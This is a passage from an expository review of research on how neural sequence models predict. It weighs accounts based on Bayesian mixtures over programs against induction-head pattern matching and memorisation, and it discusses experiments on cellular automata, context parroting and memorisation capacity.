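Context tree weighting is the Bayesian mixture over all these trees and biases. For a context s, let a and b be the numbers of zeros and ones that have followed s so far, and let KT(a, b) be the probability that the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator gives to those symbols. Then

P(s) = ½ KT(a, b) + ½ P(0s) P(1s),

where 0s and 1s are the two contexts that reach one bit further back. The first term covers the trees in which s is a leaf, and the second covers those in which it splits. At the maximum depth only KT(a, b) remains. The value for the empty context is the probability of the whole string. Computing it takes time proportional to the length of the string times the maximum depth, although the number of possible trees is astronomical.

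The string 01010101 has four zeros and four ones, so a tree without context gives it a probability of KT(4, 4), or about 0.00107. With a maximum depth of one, the tree can split only on the previous symbol. If we assume a 0 before the string, one 0 and four 1s follow a 0, and three 0s follow a 1. The split tree therefore gives the string a probability of KT(1, 4) × KT(3, 0), or about 0.00854, exactly eight times as large. The mixture gives the split tree a weight of 8/9, so its probability that the next symbol is 0 is 8/9 × 0.875 + 1/9 × 0.5, or about 0.83.

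The largest transformer matched the average regret of context tree weighting on 6,000 test strings of 256 bits, and their predictions overlap on the example string plotted in the paper. A large LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, came close. The agreement is best established for short contexts. Half of the sampled trees have a single leaf, which makes the source a biased coin, and about 70% have a depth of two or less. Grau-Moya and colleagues call their measurements for contexts of 11 or more bits less reliable because such contexts were so rare.

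The result shows that gradient descent can find a good approximation to a very large Bayesian mixture. But this mixture, like others over Markov sources, predicts by counting, so the result supports the pattern-matching account as much as the algorithmic one.

### Formal languages and program output

Fifteen further tasks came from earlier work by some of the same researchers. They include checking whether a symbol occurs an even number of times, reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting digits. Some need only a fixed number of internal states, while others need a stack or a tape. Each sequence contained several inputs with their outputs, and the score covered only the output symbols. Each network trained on all the tasks together, and the largest transformer did best by a clear margin. The test inputs were new but the tasks were the same as in training, so a network could succeed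 by recognising the task and applying a procedure stored in its weights.

The researchers compared the networks' losses on the random programs' output with an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor. To calculate the limit, they took the program behind each sequence, deleted instructions that cancel each other and any code that first ran after the last print, and counted 2.8 bits for every remaining instruction. A trimmed program of 20 instructions gives a limit of 56 bits. All the networks had an average loss below this limit, although none was given the programs.

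Beating the bound is only weak evidence that a network approximates M closely. The shortest program that prints the same output may be much shorter than the trimmed one, so M's own loss could be far below the bound. Even the smallest networks, including a two-layer transformer, beat it. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the bound as loose and say that a much tighter one would probably need far more computation. Loss also rose with the length of the underlying program, as expected of an approximation to M. However, a network that only copies earlier output might show the same trend, because longer programs can print less repetitive output.

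The researchers then tested the program-trained networks on other data without further training. On the 15 tasks, the transformers were slightly more accurate than a predictor that gives every symbol the same probability. For the Markov sources, the researchers retrained the networks on programs that print bits, and the LSTMs transferred best. That predictor is a low standard, however, since an untrained Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator would also beat it on average on these Markov sources, half of which are biased coins. The results therefore show some transfer, but not that it involved anything beyond counting.

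The networks had trained on sequences of 256 symbols. When they were tested on sequences of 1,024, the transformers' predictions deteriorated abruptly after symbol 256, and they often performed ten times worse than the other networks. LSTMs performed best. One likely reason for the transformers' failure is that they marked each position with a fixed code and had not been trained on the codes for positions beyond 256. If so, the failure comes from how they represent position, and they may still have learned something useful about the programs. But a predictor that breaks down at a fixed length does not have the bounded regret of Solomonoff's predictor.

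### Random computation before real data

If training on random programs teaches general prediction skills, it should help a network that later learns from real data. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, tested this with random neural networks in place of random programs. He passed strings of noise, or of one repeated character, through a series of LSTMs with random weights, then trained a transformer on the resulting strings.

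Bloem's theory explains why repeated passes should help. If the class of random computations includes one that copies its input unchanged, then after another pass the mixture still assigns every string at least a fixed fraction of its previous probability. A suitable LSTM, randomly initialised, also has a positive chance of carrying out one step of a universal Turing machine. With n passes for the steps and two more to set up and read the tape, the mixture therefore contains a universal machine that runs for n steps.

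But the guarantee weakens quickly. If, for illustration, the chance of drawing the right LSTM is 2^(−100), a machine that runs for 1,000 steps has a weight of about 2^(−100,000) in the mixture, and the limit on regret is about 100,000 bits. Bloem notes that the weight vanishes as the number of steps grows, so the construction does not yield the full universal distribution.

Bloem tested the trained transformer on six simple datasets without further training. He compared it with a stronger baseline than chance, a Markov model that counted what had followed the last few characters in the context, using whichever number of characters from zero to five worked best. The transformer beat chance on all the datasets and improved with size, but it beat the Markov model on only some of them. It also failed to beat the Markov model on some artificial sources designed so that a better predictor exists.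 When Bloem trained the transformer further on real data, it learned faster and generalised better than a network that had not been pretrained.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, prepared language models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters in a similar way. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the states of its neighbours. Here the grid had 12 × 12 cells, each with ten possible states, and a small random neural network determined a cell's next state from the 3 × 3 block around it. Every training sequence came from a different random rule. The researchers discarded sequences that the compression program gzip could shrink to half their size or less, because these were too regular.

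The models first trained on 164 million tokens generated by automata, then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. Gains are usually given in perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average log loss in bits per token. In the main comparison on web pages, training on automata first lowered perplexity from 14.66 to 13.82, a reduction of about 0.085 bits per token. The improvement was up to 6% in most settings and 8.6% for a model with 400 million parameters. Models also needed up to 1.6 times fewer tokens to reach the final loss of a model trained only on the target data, even counting the automata tokens. Gains on reasoning tests were modest. For example, the share of school mathematics problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

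More surprisingly, training first on 164 million tokens of automata gave a perplexity 5% lower than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of text. The main training phase already contained billions of tokens of web pages, so a little more text beforehand made almost no difference to the final perplexity, while the automata added something that was not already abundant in that phase. The result therefore does not mean that automata can replace text.

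*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, by Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (September 2026), reports experiments in which small models were trained first on one kind of data and then on a limited corpus of English, Dutch and Chinese. Starting with piano music, artificial grammars or automata with 16 states lowered the loss on language compared with a random start, but starting with English Wikipedia lowered it much more. Despite the lower loss, none of the non-language data reliably improved scores on linguistic tests.

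### How a short program can teach a network so much

It may seem odd that a network can learn anything substantial from such data. A rule for an automaton is short, and by Kolmogorov's measure running it adds almost no information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that the measure misleads here because it ignores the cost of computation. They propose a measure for a learner with limited time. For data X and a time limit T, consider all programs that can compute the probability of any possible dataset within T steps. Let P* be the one that minimises

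|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the expected code length of the data under P. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term for P* is their time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity thus measures the structure that a limited learner can use, and the entropy measures what still looks random to it.

Fair coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program predicts them as well as possible. The string 010101… also has almost no epiplexity, and its time-bounded entropy is small too. The output of a cryptographic random number generator looks like coin tosses to any efficient learner, although a short program produced it from a short secret seed. Its time-bounded entropy is therefore close to its full length, and its epiplexity is close to zero.

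In Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, epiplexity can exceed the length of the program that generated the data. The rules fit in a few lines, and an observer with unlimited time could predict any later state by running them. An observer with limited time can predict better by learning which shapes recur, how they move and what happens when they collide, and a description of these patterns is longer than the rules. The best predictor for such an observer is therefore not the shortest program that generates the data, which makes it harder to treat a transformer as a slightly imperfect Solomonoff predictor.

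One can estimate epiplexity by training a network and measuring the area between its loss curve and its final loss. If the loss fell in a straight line from 3 bits to 1 bit per symbol over a million symbols, the estimate would be a million bits. Finzi and colleagues also give a stricter method, which is to train a second network on data generated by the first and add up the differences between their predictions. They prove only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least with the logarithm of their length, which is very slow. The claim that natural data contain much more is empirical.

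Epiplexity measures how much structure a network learns, but not what kind of structure. Finzi and colleagues say that a high value does not guarantee transfer to any particular task.

### What transfer can and cannot establish

A network trained on random programs might predict text better because it has learned to weigh programs by length. It might also have learned to find earlier occurrences of a pattern, copy what followed and track positions, all of which help with text.

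Some of the evidence favours this second explanation. When Lee and colleagues reset the attention layers between the two phases, most of the benefit disappeared. Keeping the other layers made no difference for code and was slightly harmful for web pages. Training on automata also produced many attention heads that resembled induction heads. The researchers set a threshold that 1% of the heads in untrained networks exceeded, and 22 times as many exceeded it after this training. The test detected copying, though attention could also take part in more elaborate inference.

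A network can apply an automaton's rule by copying, if it finds an earlier cell with the same 3 × 3 surroundings and repeats what happened to it. With two states per cell there are only 512 possible surroundings, and a context of 1,024 tokens contains more than 3,500 cell updates, so matches should be common. Lee and colleagues found that two-state automata kept improving the language model as the data grew, while the benefits of automata with more states levelled off. With ten states there are a billion possible surroundings, and exact matches must be rare unless the grid settles into repeating patterns. Those automata also helped, so lookup may not account for the whole gain.

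Other comparisons suggest that much of the benefit doesn't require a variety of programs. Lee and colleagues also prepared models with strings of correctly nested brackets, which all follow the same rule. The brackets produced about a third of the automata's gain on web pages, half on mathematics and nearly all on code. Veitsman and colleagues found that piano music did about as well as the artificial grammars, although no short program generated it, and that even random integers helped a little. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better starting point for the weights. But Lee and colleagues found that setting the weights by formula, or copying only simple statistics of the weights from a model trained on automata, recovered almost none of the improvement.

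The missing control is a second training set that matches the program output on the surface but does not come from the programs. Researchers could fit a context tree to each program's output, sample new strings from it, and keep those that compress as well as the original and contain repeats of similar number and length. Learning to copy and count would help a network predict these strings as much as it helps with the program output, but learning a rule such as "make each run one longer than the last" would not help.

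Both networks would then train on the same text. If they improved equally, the programs would have contributed nothing beyond their surface patterns. If the program-trained network improved more, the reason might still not be that it weighs programs by length, because programs may also teach it useful ways of counting and keeping track. To check whether it does weigh them by length, both networks would have to be tested before they see any text, on new strings where copying and a short program predict different symbols. On the algorithmic account, the program-trained network should favour the short program's continuation, and this preference should weaken by about 2.8 bits for every instruction added to the program. A third network could train on the same programs with the long ones made as common as the short ones. If it showed no preference for short programs, the program-trained network's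 preference would have come from its training data. If it showed the same preference, the architecture or gradient descent would be the more likely source.

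## The case for pattern matching within the context

Training on cellular automata strengthened attention heads that copy from earlier in the string. Such heads may explain much of what transformers do with new strings, without assuming that the models weigh programs. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives an early explanation of why training would produce a general ability to complete patterns. Written text often contains series of items that follow one pattern, so when a prompt shows a few such items and the start of another, the most likely continuation often completes the pattern.

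### The two-layer induction head

The induction head is the best-understood matching circuit. It needs two layers of attention. In the string d a b c a, for example, a first-layer head at each position attends one step back and adds a copy of the previous symbol to the current vector, so the vector at b records both the b and the a before it. In the second layer, the query at the final a matches keys at positions whose previous symbol was a. Only the key at b matches, so the head puts nearly all its weight there, copies the b and raises its probability as the next symbol. A single layer cannot do this because the vector at b initially contains no information about the preceding a.

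*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated block of random tokens. When the block repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time, and makes that token more probable. Because the tokens are random, stored knowledge of common word pairs doesn't help predict them.

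Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and performed more than 50,000 ablations, disabling a head and measuring the effect. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Most of this improvement appeared during a short phase early in training, when induction heads also formed. When changes to the architecture shifted the timing of this phase, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues hypothesised that induction heads also perform most in-context learning in large models, but their evidence for this was mainly correlational.

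### Averaging over matches

If the current symbol has occurred several times, the second layer can spread its attention over all the matches. In the string 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1, the last symbol is a 1, and the three earlier 1s were followed by 1, 0 and 0. A head that weights these matches equally will output 0 with weight 2/3 and 1 with weight 1/3, which are the observed transition frequencies from 1.

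Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains with two or three states. Every training sequence came from a new chain with random transition probabilities. If state i has led to state j on c of its N earlier occurrences, and there are k states, the best estimate of the probability of moving from i to j is

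(c + 1) / (N + k).

This is similar to the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate but adds one to each count instead of one half. In the example, it gives a probability of 3/5 that the next symbol is 0. Edelman and colleagues constructed weights that make a two-layer transformer compute the unsmoothed frequencies, and the trained networks showed the same attention pattern. The networks' losses approached that of the exact Bayesian predictor, which for such sources only matches contexts and counts the symbols that followed them.

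During training, the networks first gave every symbol the same probability, then used the overall frequency of each symbol in the context, and then switched quite suddenly to transition frequencies. When the researchers changed the training chains so that overall frequencies were no longer useful, the networks learned to use transition frequencies sooner.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, have since traced this circuit in two-layer transformers that also contain feedforward blocks. They replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the prediction changed. The important connections again ran from a first layer that retrieves the previous state to a second layer that finds matches. This circuit took over only when the training data contained enough different chains.

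### Longer and looser matches

Matching on a single symbol is too crude for most strings. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, found a circuit for longer matches in an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 each attended one step back, so after layer 3 every position had information about the two symbols before it. The head in layer 5 then attended to symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the latest two symbols. Akyürek and colleagues called this an n-gram head, after the term for a run of n consecutive symbols. Adding fixed heads of this kind to language models with 340 million parameters reduced perplexity on ordinary text by up to 6.7%.

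Matches can also be approximate. Attention compares vectors, so the query for "kitten" may partly match the key for an earlier "cat". Olsson and colleagues proposed that large models use this kind of nearest-neighbour matching, and that it extends induction heads from literal repetition to more abstract patterns.

Disabling induction heads destroys in-context learning in some pretrained language models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests on artificial token sequences with a hierarchical structure. With all the induction heads disabled, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before. Disabling an equal number of other heads had little effect. However, knowledge of language could not help the models with these sequences, and few-shot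 tasks in ordinary language often require it.

### Function vectors and few-shot tasks

The correct completion of the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" is "small", which does not appear in the prompt. In tasks like this, a model seems to rely more on function-vector heads, whose combined output represents the task. Adding that output to the model's activations can make it perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples.

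To identify these heads, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then give the model prompts with shuffled example answers, replace the head's output with its average, and measure how much the replacement raises the model's score for the right answer.

Yin and Stein­hardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, using ten examples per prompt, after ablating 1% to 20% of a model's heads. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads, and the difference was greater in larger models.

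Heads that score highly as induction heads tend to score fairly highly as function-vector heads, and vice versa. As a control, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablation of induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect.

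The results were different for the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the gain between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, this gain depended more on induction heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. The two findings are compatible because long texts repeat names and phrases, which an induction head can copy. Much of the earlier disagreement came from using "in-context learning" for both measures.

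*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division of roles between induction heads and function-vector heads in three more models: a standard transformer, one that gained layers during training, and one that applied the same layers repeatedly. The last two relied more on induction heads than the standard model did, but in all three, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads.

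Ablation can underestimate a mechanism's contribution if other heads take over. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) disabled the five strongest induction heads in each of several models and measured how much of the gain from repeating random blocks disappeared. The loss ranged from 63.7% of the gain down to 3.6% in GPT-2-large. That model continued to copy, so other heads must have been able to do it. Yin and Steinhardt removed far more heads, which makes this problem less likely in their experiment but does not rule it out.

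Estimates of how much function-vector heads contribute could also be misleading. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides these heads into "writers" and "cancellers". If the cancellers oppose the writers, removing both groups together will make the writers' contribution look smaller than it is.

Yin and Steinhardt also used the Pythia models' public training checkpoints to track how the heads develop. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many induction heads later became function-vector heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that learning to copy helps models learn the more complex mechanism.

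*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports an experiment that bears on this conjecture. The training omitted the loss on tokens that an induction head could predict, which removed much of the reward for copying. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads but still learned few-shot tasks whose answers were not in the prompt. They retained some copying, so a small amount of it may still be necessary.

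A function vector forms in a way that resembles averaging over matches. With its attention weights held fixed, a head outputs a weighted sum of contributions from the examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) found that examples that unambiguously identify the task attract more attention. When the researchers swapped the keys of ambiguous and unambiguous examples, the attention moved with the keys.

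But the sum specifies which task to perform, and the knowledge that "small" is the opposite of "big" comes from the model's weights. Few-shot tasks of this kind are therefore evidence against an account based on copying alone. They do not show that the model searches over programs, since it may only be selecting a task it has already learned.

### Patterns in unfamiliar symbols

Researchers can reduce the role of stored knowledge by replacing familiar symbols with arbitrary ones. Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, did this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule. They wrote the grids as digits and asked language models to complete the missing one. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, solved 85 of 800 problems, far fewer than newer models solve. When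 random tokens from its vocabulary replaced the digits, it solved 44 on average. The model cannot have recalled the solutions it gave in random tokens word for word, though the drop suggests that familiar symbols had helped.

Mirchandani and colleagues also generated new tasks by combining operations such as reversing, swapping and repeating. The same model completed 75% of these correctly with ordinary symbols and 58% with random tokens. The average includes tasks with no operation, where the model only had to repeat the input, so it overstates success on real transformations.

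Some transformations need more than literal matching. In one example from Mirchandani and colleagues, the prompt shows 5 3 0 becoming 3 5 and 7 6 1 becoming 6 7, and the model must then turn 4 8 5 into 8 4. Because 4 8 5 has not occurred before, a copier that compares symbols has nothing useful to copy. A head that compares positions could succeed, because the first symbol of each output is the second symbol of the input. This is still a form of matching if the model retrieves a position from the earlier examples and applies it to the new one.

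A program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations solved 130 of the 800 puzzles, considerably more than the language models of the time. The language models could complete a broad range of patterns, but their results give no particular reason to think they were carrying out such a search.

### Context parroting

The clearest case for the strength of plain copying comes from forecasting. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, had noticed that Chronos, a transformer trained on many kinds of time series, often forecasts a chaotic system by copying an earlier part of its context. They turned this habit into a short algorithm:

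1. Take the last D points of the context.
2. Compare them with every earlier stretch of D points, and choose the one at the smallest distance.
3. Copy whatever followed that stretch up to the end of the context, and repeat the copy until the forecast is long enough.

They tested it against six pretrained forecasting models on 135 chaotic systems, from fields such as neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics. The pretrained models had learned from other time series and received no further training on these systems. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, and the Lyapunov time is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Each predictor received 512 points and forecast the next 300, which covered ten Lyapunov times.

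Zhang and Gilpin scored the forecasts in several ways. One measure, on a scale from 0 to 200, divides each error by the combined size of the true and predicted values. Another measures how far the long-run distribution of predicted states differs from the true one. Parroting did better than all six models on both measures and needed about a millionth of the computation of Chronos.

The next table gives the mean absolute error over 50 steps on four more tasks: a turbulent flow, heart recordings, 28 coupled electronic circuits, and 23 simulated oscillators that influence one another.

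| Predictor | Turbulence | Heart recordings | Circuits | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context parroting | 0.403 | 0.624 | 0.083 | 0.004 |
| Moirai | 0.382 | 0.684 | 0.213 | 0.004 |
| Chronos | 0.431 | 0.873 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| Time-MoE | 0.394 | 0.799 | 0.206 | 0.070 |
| TimesFM | 0.510 | 0.723 | 0.196 | 0.624 |
| DynaMix | 0.505 | 0.777 | 0.425 | 0.076 |
| Chronos Bolt | 0.567 | 0.752 | 0.349 | 0.961 |

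Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between forecasts. On the heart recordings, for example, the standard deviation for parroting was 0.315, about five times its lead over Moirai.

Good scores for parroting do not prove that the other models parrot. Forecasts from TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos Bolt often failed differently, by settling towards the average. Zhang and Gilpin attribute this in TimesFM and Time-MoE to training on squared error, which favours the average when the future is uncertain. Chronos trains on log loss, and it was the best of the transformers on the chaotic systems. It also beat parroting when the context was short, so it must use other methods too, such as continuing a local trend.

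The study also explains why predictions can improve steadily with more context even if the predictor never discovers a rule. A longer record of a chaotic system is more likely to contain a state close to the current one. If the system's states fill out a shape of fractal dimension d, the distance to the nearest earlier state shrinks with context length L roughly as

L^(−1/d).

The one-step forecast error shrinks at the same rate. For a two-dimensional shape, four times as much context halves the error. Across the chaotic systems, the measured rates had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the predicted rates. Other researchers had found similar steady improvement when language models forecast such systems, and Zhang and Gilpin suggest that pattern matching could partly explain it.

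*A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) objects that parroting inherently misses what makes a system chaotic, because its forecasts eventually repeat, whereas a chaotic system never settles into a cycle. Zhang and Gilpin had already acknowledged that the forecasts are periodic, but argued that a long enough copied stretch reproduces the measurable properties of chaos over any finite time. The 2026 paper proposes an alternative that still predicts from similar states in the context, but can choose a new set of them at every step and so escapes the fixed cycle.

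### Predictions that no earlier match supports

Context parroting fails on the growing runs, as does any method that copies literally from its context. A longer context of the same kind doesn't help, because every new run is longer than all the earlier ones.

A richer matcher could succeed if it compared something other than symbols, such as the number of zeros in the current run minus the number in the previous run, which earlier layers could compute. After the sixth zero, this difference is 0. The difference was also 0 once in each of the second to sixth runs, and the next symbol was a 0 every time. A Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate based on these five matches gives another 0 a probability of about 0.92, so encoding it takes only 0.13 bits instead of 2. After the seventh zero, the difference is 1, and in earlier runs a 1 always followed that difference.

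This defence implies that most of the computation goes into finding the difference between runs. If the features can be arbitrarily complex, almost any prediction could count as matching, and the account would be impossible to refute. To test it, researchers have to specify what the model compares.

Akyürek and colleagues offer such a test with random finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states, and its current state determines which symbols it can print and which state follows each one. Their automata had up to 12 states and 18 symbols. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, and none of the test automata had appeared in training. A model that had inferred the automaton would track its state, while an n-gram model would use only the last few symbols. Their predictions differ when the same recent symbols can lead to different states.

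Transformers trained on enough automata predicted the next symbol better than ordinary n-gram models did, but this doesn't by itself show that they inferred the automaton. A 12-layer transformer's predictions were closer to those of a 3-gram model, which uses the last two symbols, than to those of an algorithm that tries to reconstruct the automaton. The distances were 0.21 and 0.31, on a scale where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means that two predictors have no possible symbol in common. The transformer's distance from the true probabilities was 0.36.

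The closest predictor, at 0.16, was a small network whose only inputs were three sets of symbol frequencies: those across the whole context, those after earlier occurrences of the latest symbol, and those after earlier occurrences of the latest two symbols. Much of the transformer's advantage over plain counting may therefore come from learning how to combine counts. There was also no sign that the n-gram head in the smaller transformer gave more weight to earlier positions where the automaton had been in the same state.

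These distances cover only the first 100 symbols of each prompt, which give little evidence about the automaton. Exact Bayesian predictions might also stay close to n-gram statistics this early, but there is no known efficient way to compute them. The reconstruction algorithm is an imperfect substitute because, unlike the transformer, it used no information about how the researchers generated their automata. So the experiment favours richer pattern matching over explicit inference of the automaton, but the transformer may still do some explicit inference.

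Copying gives the wrong value for some numerical patterns. Mirchandani and colleagues asked language models to continue a wave whose swings grow, which requires values that have not yet appeared in the context. A literal copier would repeat an earlier, smaller swing. Larger models and longer contexts produced better continuations. The models may have compared the shapes of successive swings and used what they had learned about the order of numbers. Zhang and Gilpin acknowledge a related limit of parroting, which assumes that a series keeps the same statistical properties over time.

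The strongest evidence of computation beyond matching is in *In-Context Algebra* (2025). Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues trained transformers on products of elements in a group, a set with an operation that behaves much like addition on a clock face. The symbols for the elements changed meaning from one sequence to the next, so the transformers could not memorise a fixed meaning for any symbol. They still reached almost perfect accuracy and could handle groups that were not in their training data.

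One of its mechanisms was still a form of copying. If the context contained a·b = c, a dedicated head could copy c as the answer to b·a. Another mechanism recognised the identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged, as zero does in addition. A third tracked which symbols belonged to the group and used this to rule out answers. Suppose a group has only the elements p, q and r, and the context shows p·p = r and p·q = p. Multiplying p by different elements must give different results, so p·r must be q, even if q has not appeared as an answer in the context.

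These mechanisms are specific to algebra, the only thing the networks trained on, so a language model may not have anything similar. They do show that next-token training can produce in-context computation that copying alone cannot explain. But they are a few specialised procedures, and none requires the network to compare programs or weigh them by length.

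## The case for memorised sequences and memorised tasks

Words mostly keep their meanings from one text to the next, unlike the symbols in Todd and colleagues' algebra problems. A language model's training text also contains most well-known sequences and many instances of most common tasks, so a model could do well on many prompts by remembering them.

Researchers use "memorisation" for two claims. One is that a model stores particular sequences and reproduces them. The other is that it stores tasks, meaning procedures that work on many inputs, and uses the context only to pick one. A model that has stored the growing runs as a sequence can continue that string but has no advantage on runs of twos separated by threes. A model that has stored the task of making each run one longer can continue both strings, but it has nothing to retrieve for a rule that was absent from its training.

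### Memorisation measured in bits

A common test for memorised sequences is to give a model the start of a training passage and see whether it produces the rest. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues object in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that a correct continuation can also come from a general ability. For example, if the training text contains the question "What is 2^100?" followed by the 31-digit answer, a model that is good at arithmetic could give the answer even if it had never seen it.

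Morris and colleagues therefore count only the bits that a model saves beyond what general knowledge of the source would save. They compare the trained model, which gives a string x the probability p(x), with a reference model that stands for the true source and gives it r(x). With code lengths estimated from log loss, the number of memorised bits is

log₂ [ max(p(x), r(x)) / r(x) ].

If the reference model needs 30 bits to encode a string and the trained model needs 12, the trained model has memorised 18 bits of it. If the trained model needs more bits than the reference model, the number of memorised bits is zero.

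For ordinary text nobody knows the true source, so the reference has to be another language model, usually one trained on much more text. The measure then depends on how good that reference is, because any general regularity that the model under study has learned and the reference hasn't will count as memorisation.

An artificial language avoids this problem. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 60 symbols in six categories of ten: A, B, C, D, E and U. Every string has six symbols. Five of them form a core, with one symbol from each of the categories A to E in that order, and a U symbol comes either before or after the core. A predictor that knows nothing gives each symbol a probability of 1/60 and needs 6 log₂ 60, or 35.44 bits, for a string. A predictor that knows the grammar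 perfectly, but not which strings occurred in training, has to encode one of two positions for the U and one of ten symbols in each of six places:

log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits.

A network that generalises perfectly therefore saves 14.51 bits per string. Any further saving on training strings must come from memorising which strings were in the training set.

The excess cannot be large. The grammar allows 100,000 cores, and training used half of them, so a network that had memorised exactly which half would save one further bit per training string, on average. But it would give strings with unseen cores a probability near zero, so its loss on them could rise without limit.

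### How much a model can store

To measure how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues used random strings as training data, so that there was no pattern to generalise. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model could encode such strings in fewer bits only by memorising some of their content. They trained transformers with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on datasets of different sizes and added up the bits that each model had stored.

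The transformers memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total amount they memorised rose until it reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 of the random strings. Keeping each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision did not store data. Gradient descent may not find the best way to pack the strings, so these figures are lower limits on what the architecture could hold.

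How much a transformer stores per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which a different family of transformers memorised random labels. Storage again grew about linearly with the number of parameters, but at only 0.78 to 0.83 bits each.

Morris and colleagues then trained on web text, which does contain patterns. They removed duplicates carefully, since repeated passages would blur the comparison between training and test text. With little data, the models memorised individual passages. Loss on new text rose as the information in the data approached the models' capacity, then fell quickly once it exceeded that capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for each passage must share information between passages, and that this sharing produces generalisation.

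They also gave the models the first 32 tokens of a 64-token passage and checked whether the models completed it exactly. Models trained on very small sets completed every training passage. Those trained on the largest sets completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, so an exact completion by these models was not evidence that they had stored the sequence.

These measurements give the main objection to the view that models learn only by storing sequences. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters whose developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, if that rate holds for models this large, it could store 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. Even if a good compressor reduced the text to a tenth of its size, the text would still be almost 200 times too large to fit.

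A model may use its capacity unevenly, which the average does not show. Storing a passage that occurs a thousand times in the training text lowers the loss on every occurrence, so training favours storing common passages. Famous sequences are common, and people testing a model are likely to think of them. A model could therefore recall the Fibonacci numbers or a well-known poem despite its limited capacity, but that limit means recall cannot explain most of its predictions.

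The limit is also much less of a problem for stored tasks. If a task took, say, 10,000 bits, the same model could hold almost three million such tasks, and each would work for any number of inputs.

### Whether memorising comes first

Morris and colleagues conclude that models memorise until their capacity fills and then begin to generalise. Wang and colleagues disagree. They trained three transformers of different sizes on their artificial language for a million steps and tracked the loss on strings with familiar cores and with new ones. In all three, both losses fell together towards the level that perfect knowledge of the grammar would give. The two larger networks only later began to show a lower loss on the strings they had seen.

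They also compared training strings with new grammatical strings, one pair at a time. Early in training, either string was about equally likely to get the higher probability. By the end, the training string got the higher probability in almost every comparison in the largest network, in about 88% of comparisons in the middle one, and in only slightly more than half in the smallest. In the largest network, the loss on new strings had also risen far above the level the grammar justifies.

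The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Morris and colleagues mostly compared models that had finished training on datasets of different sizes, whereas Wang and colleagues followed the same network through training. A network with spare capacity may learn the grammar first, memorise its training set later and look like a pure memoriser at the end.

A rough calculation suggests that capacity mattered in the artificial language too. Based on their layer sizes, the three networks have about 2,000, 29,000 and 200,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, they could store about 7,000, 100,000 and 700,000 bits. Specifying which half of the 100,000 cores occurred in training takes about 100,000 bits. The smallest network was too small to store this list, the middle one could barely fit it, and the largest could fit it easily, which matches how strongly each came to favour familiar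 strings. At the lower rate of 0.8 bits per parameter, the middle network could have stored only part of the list.

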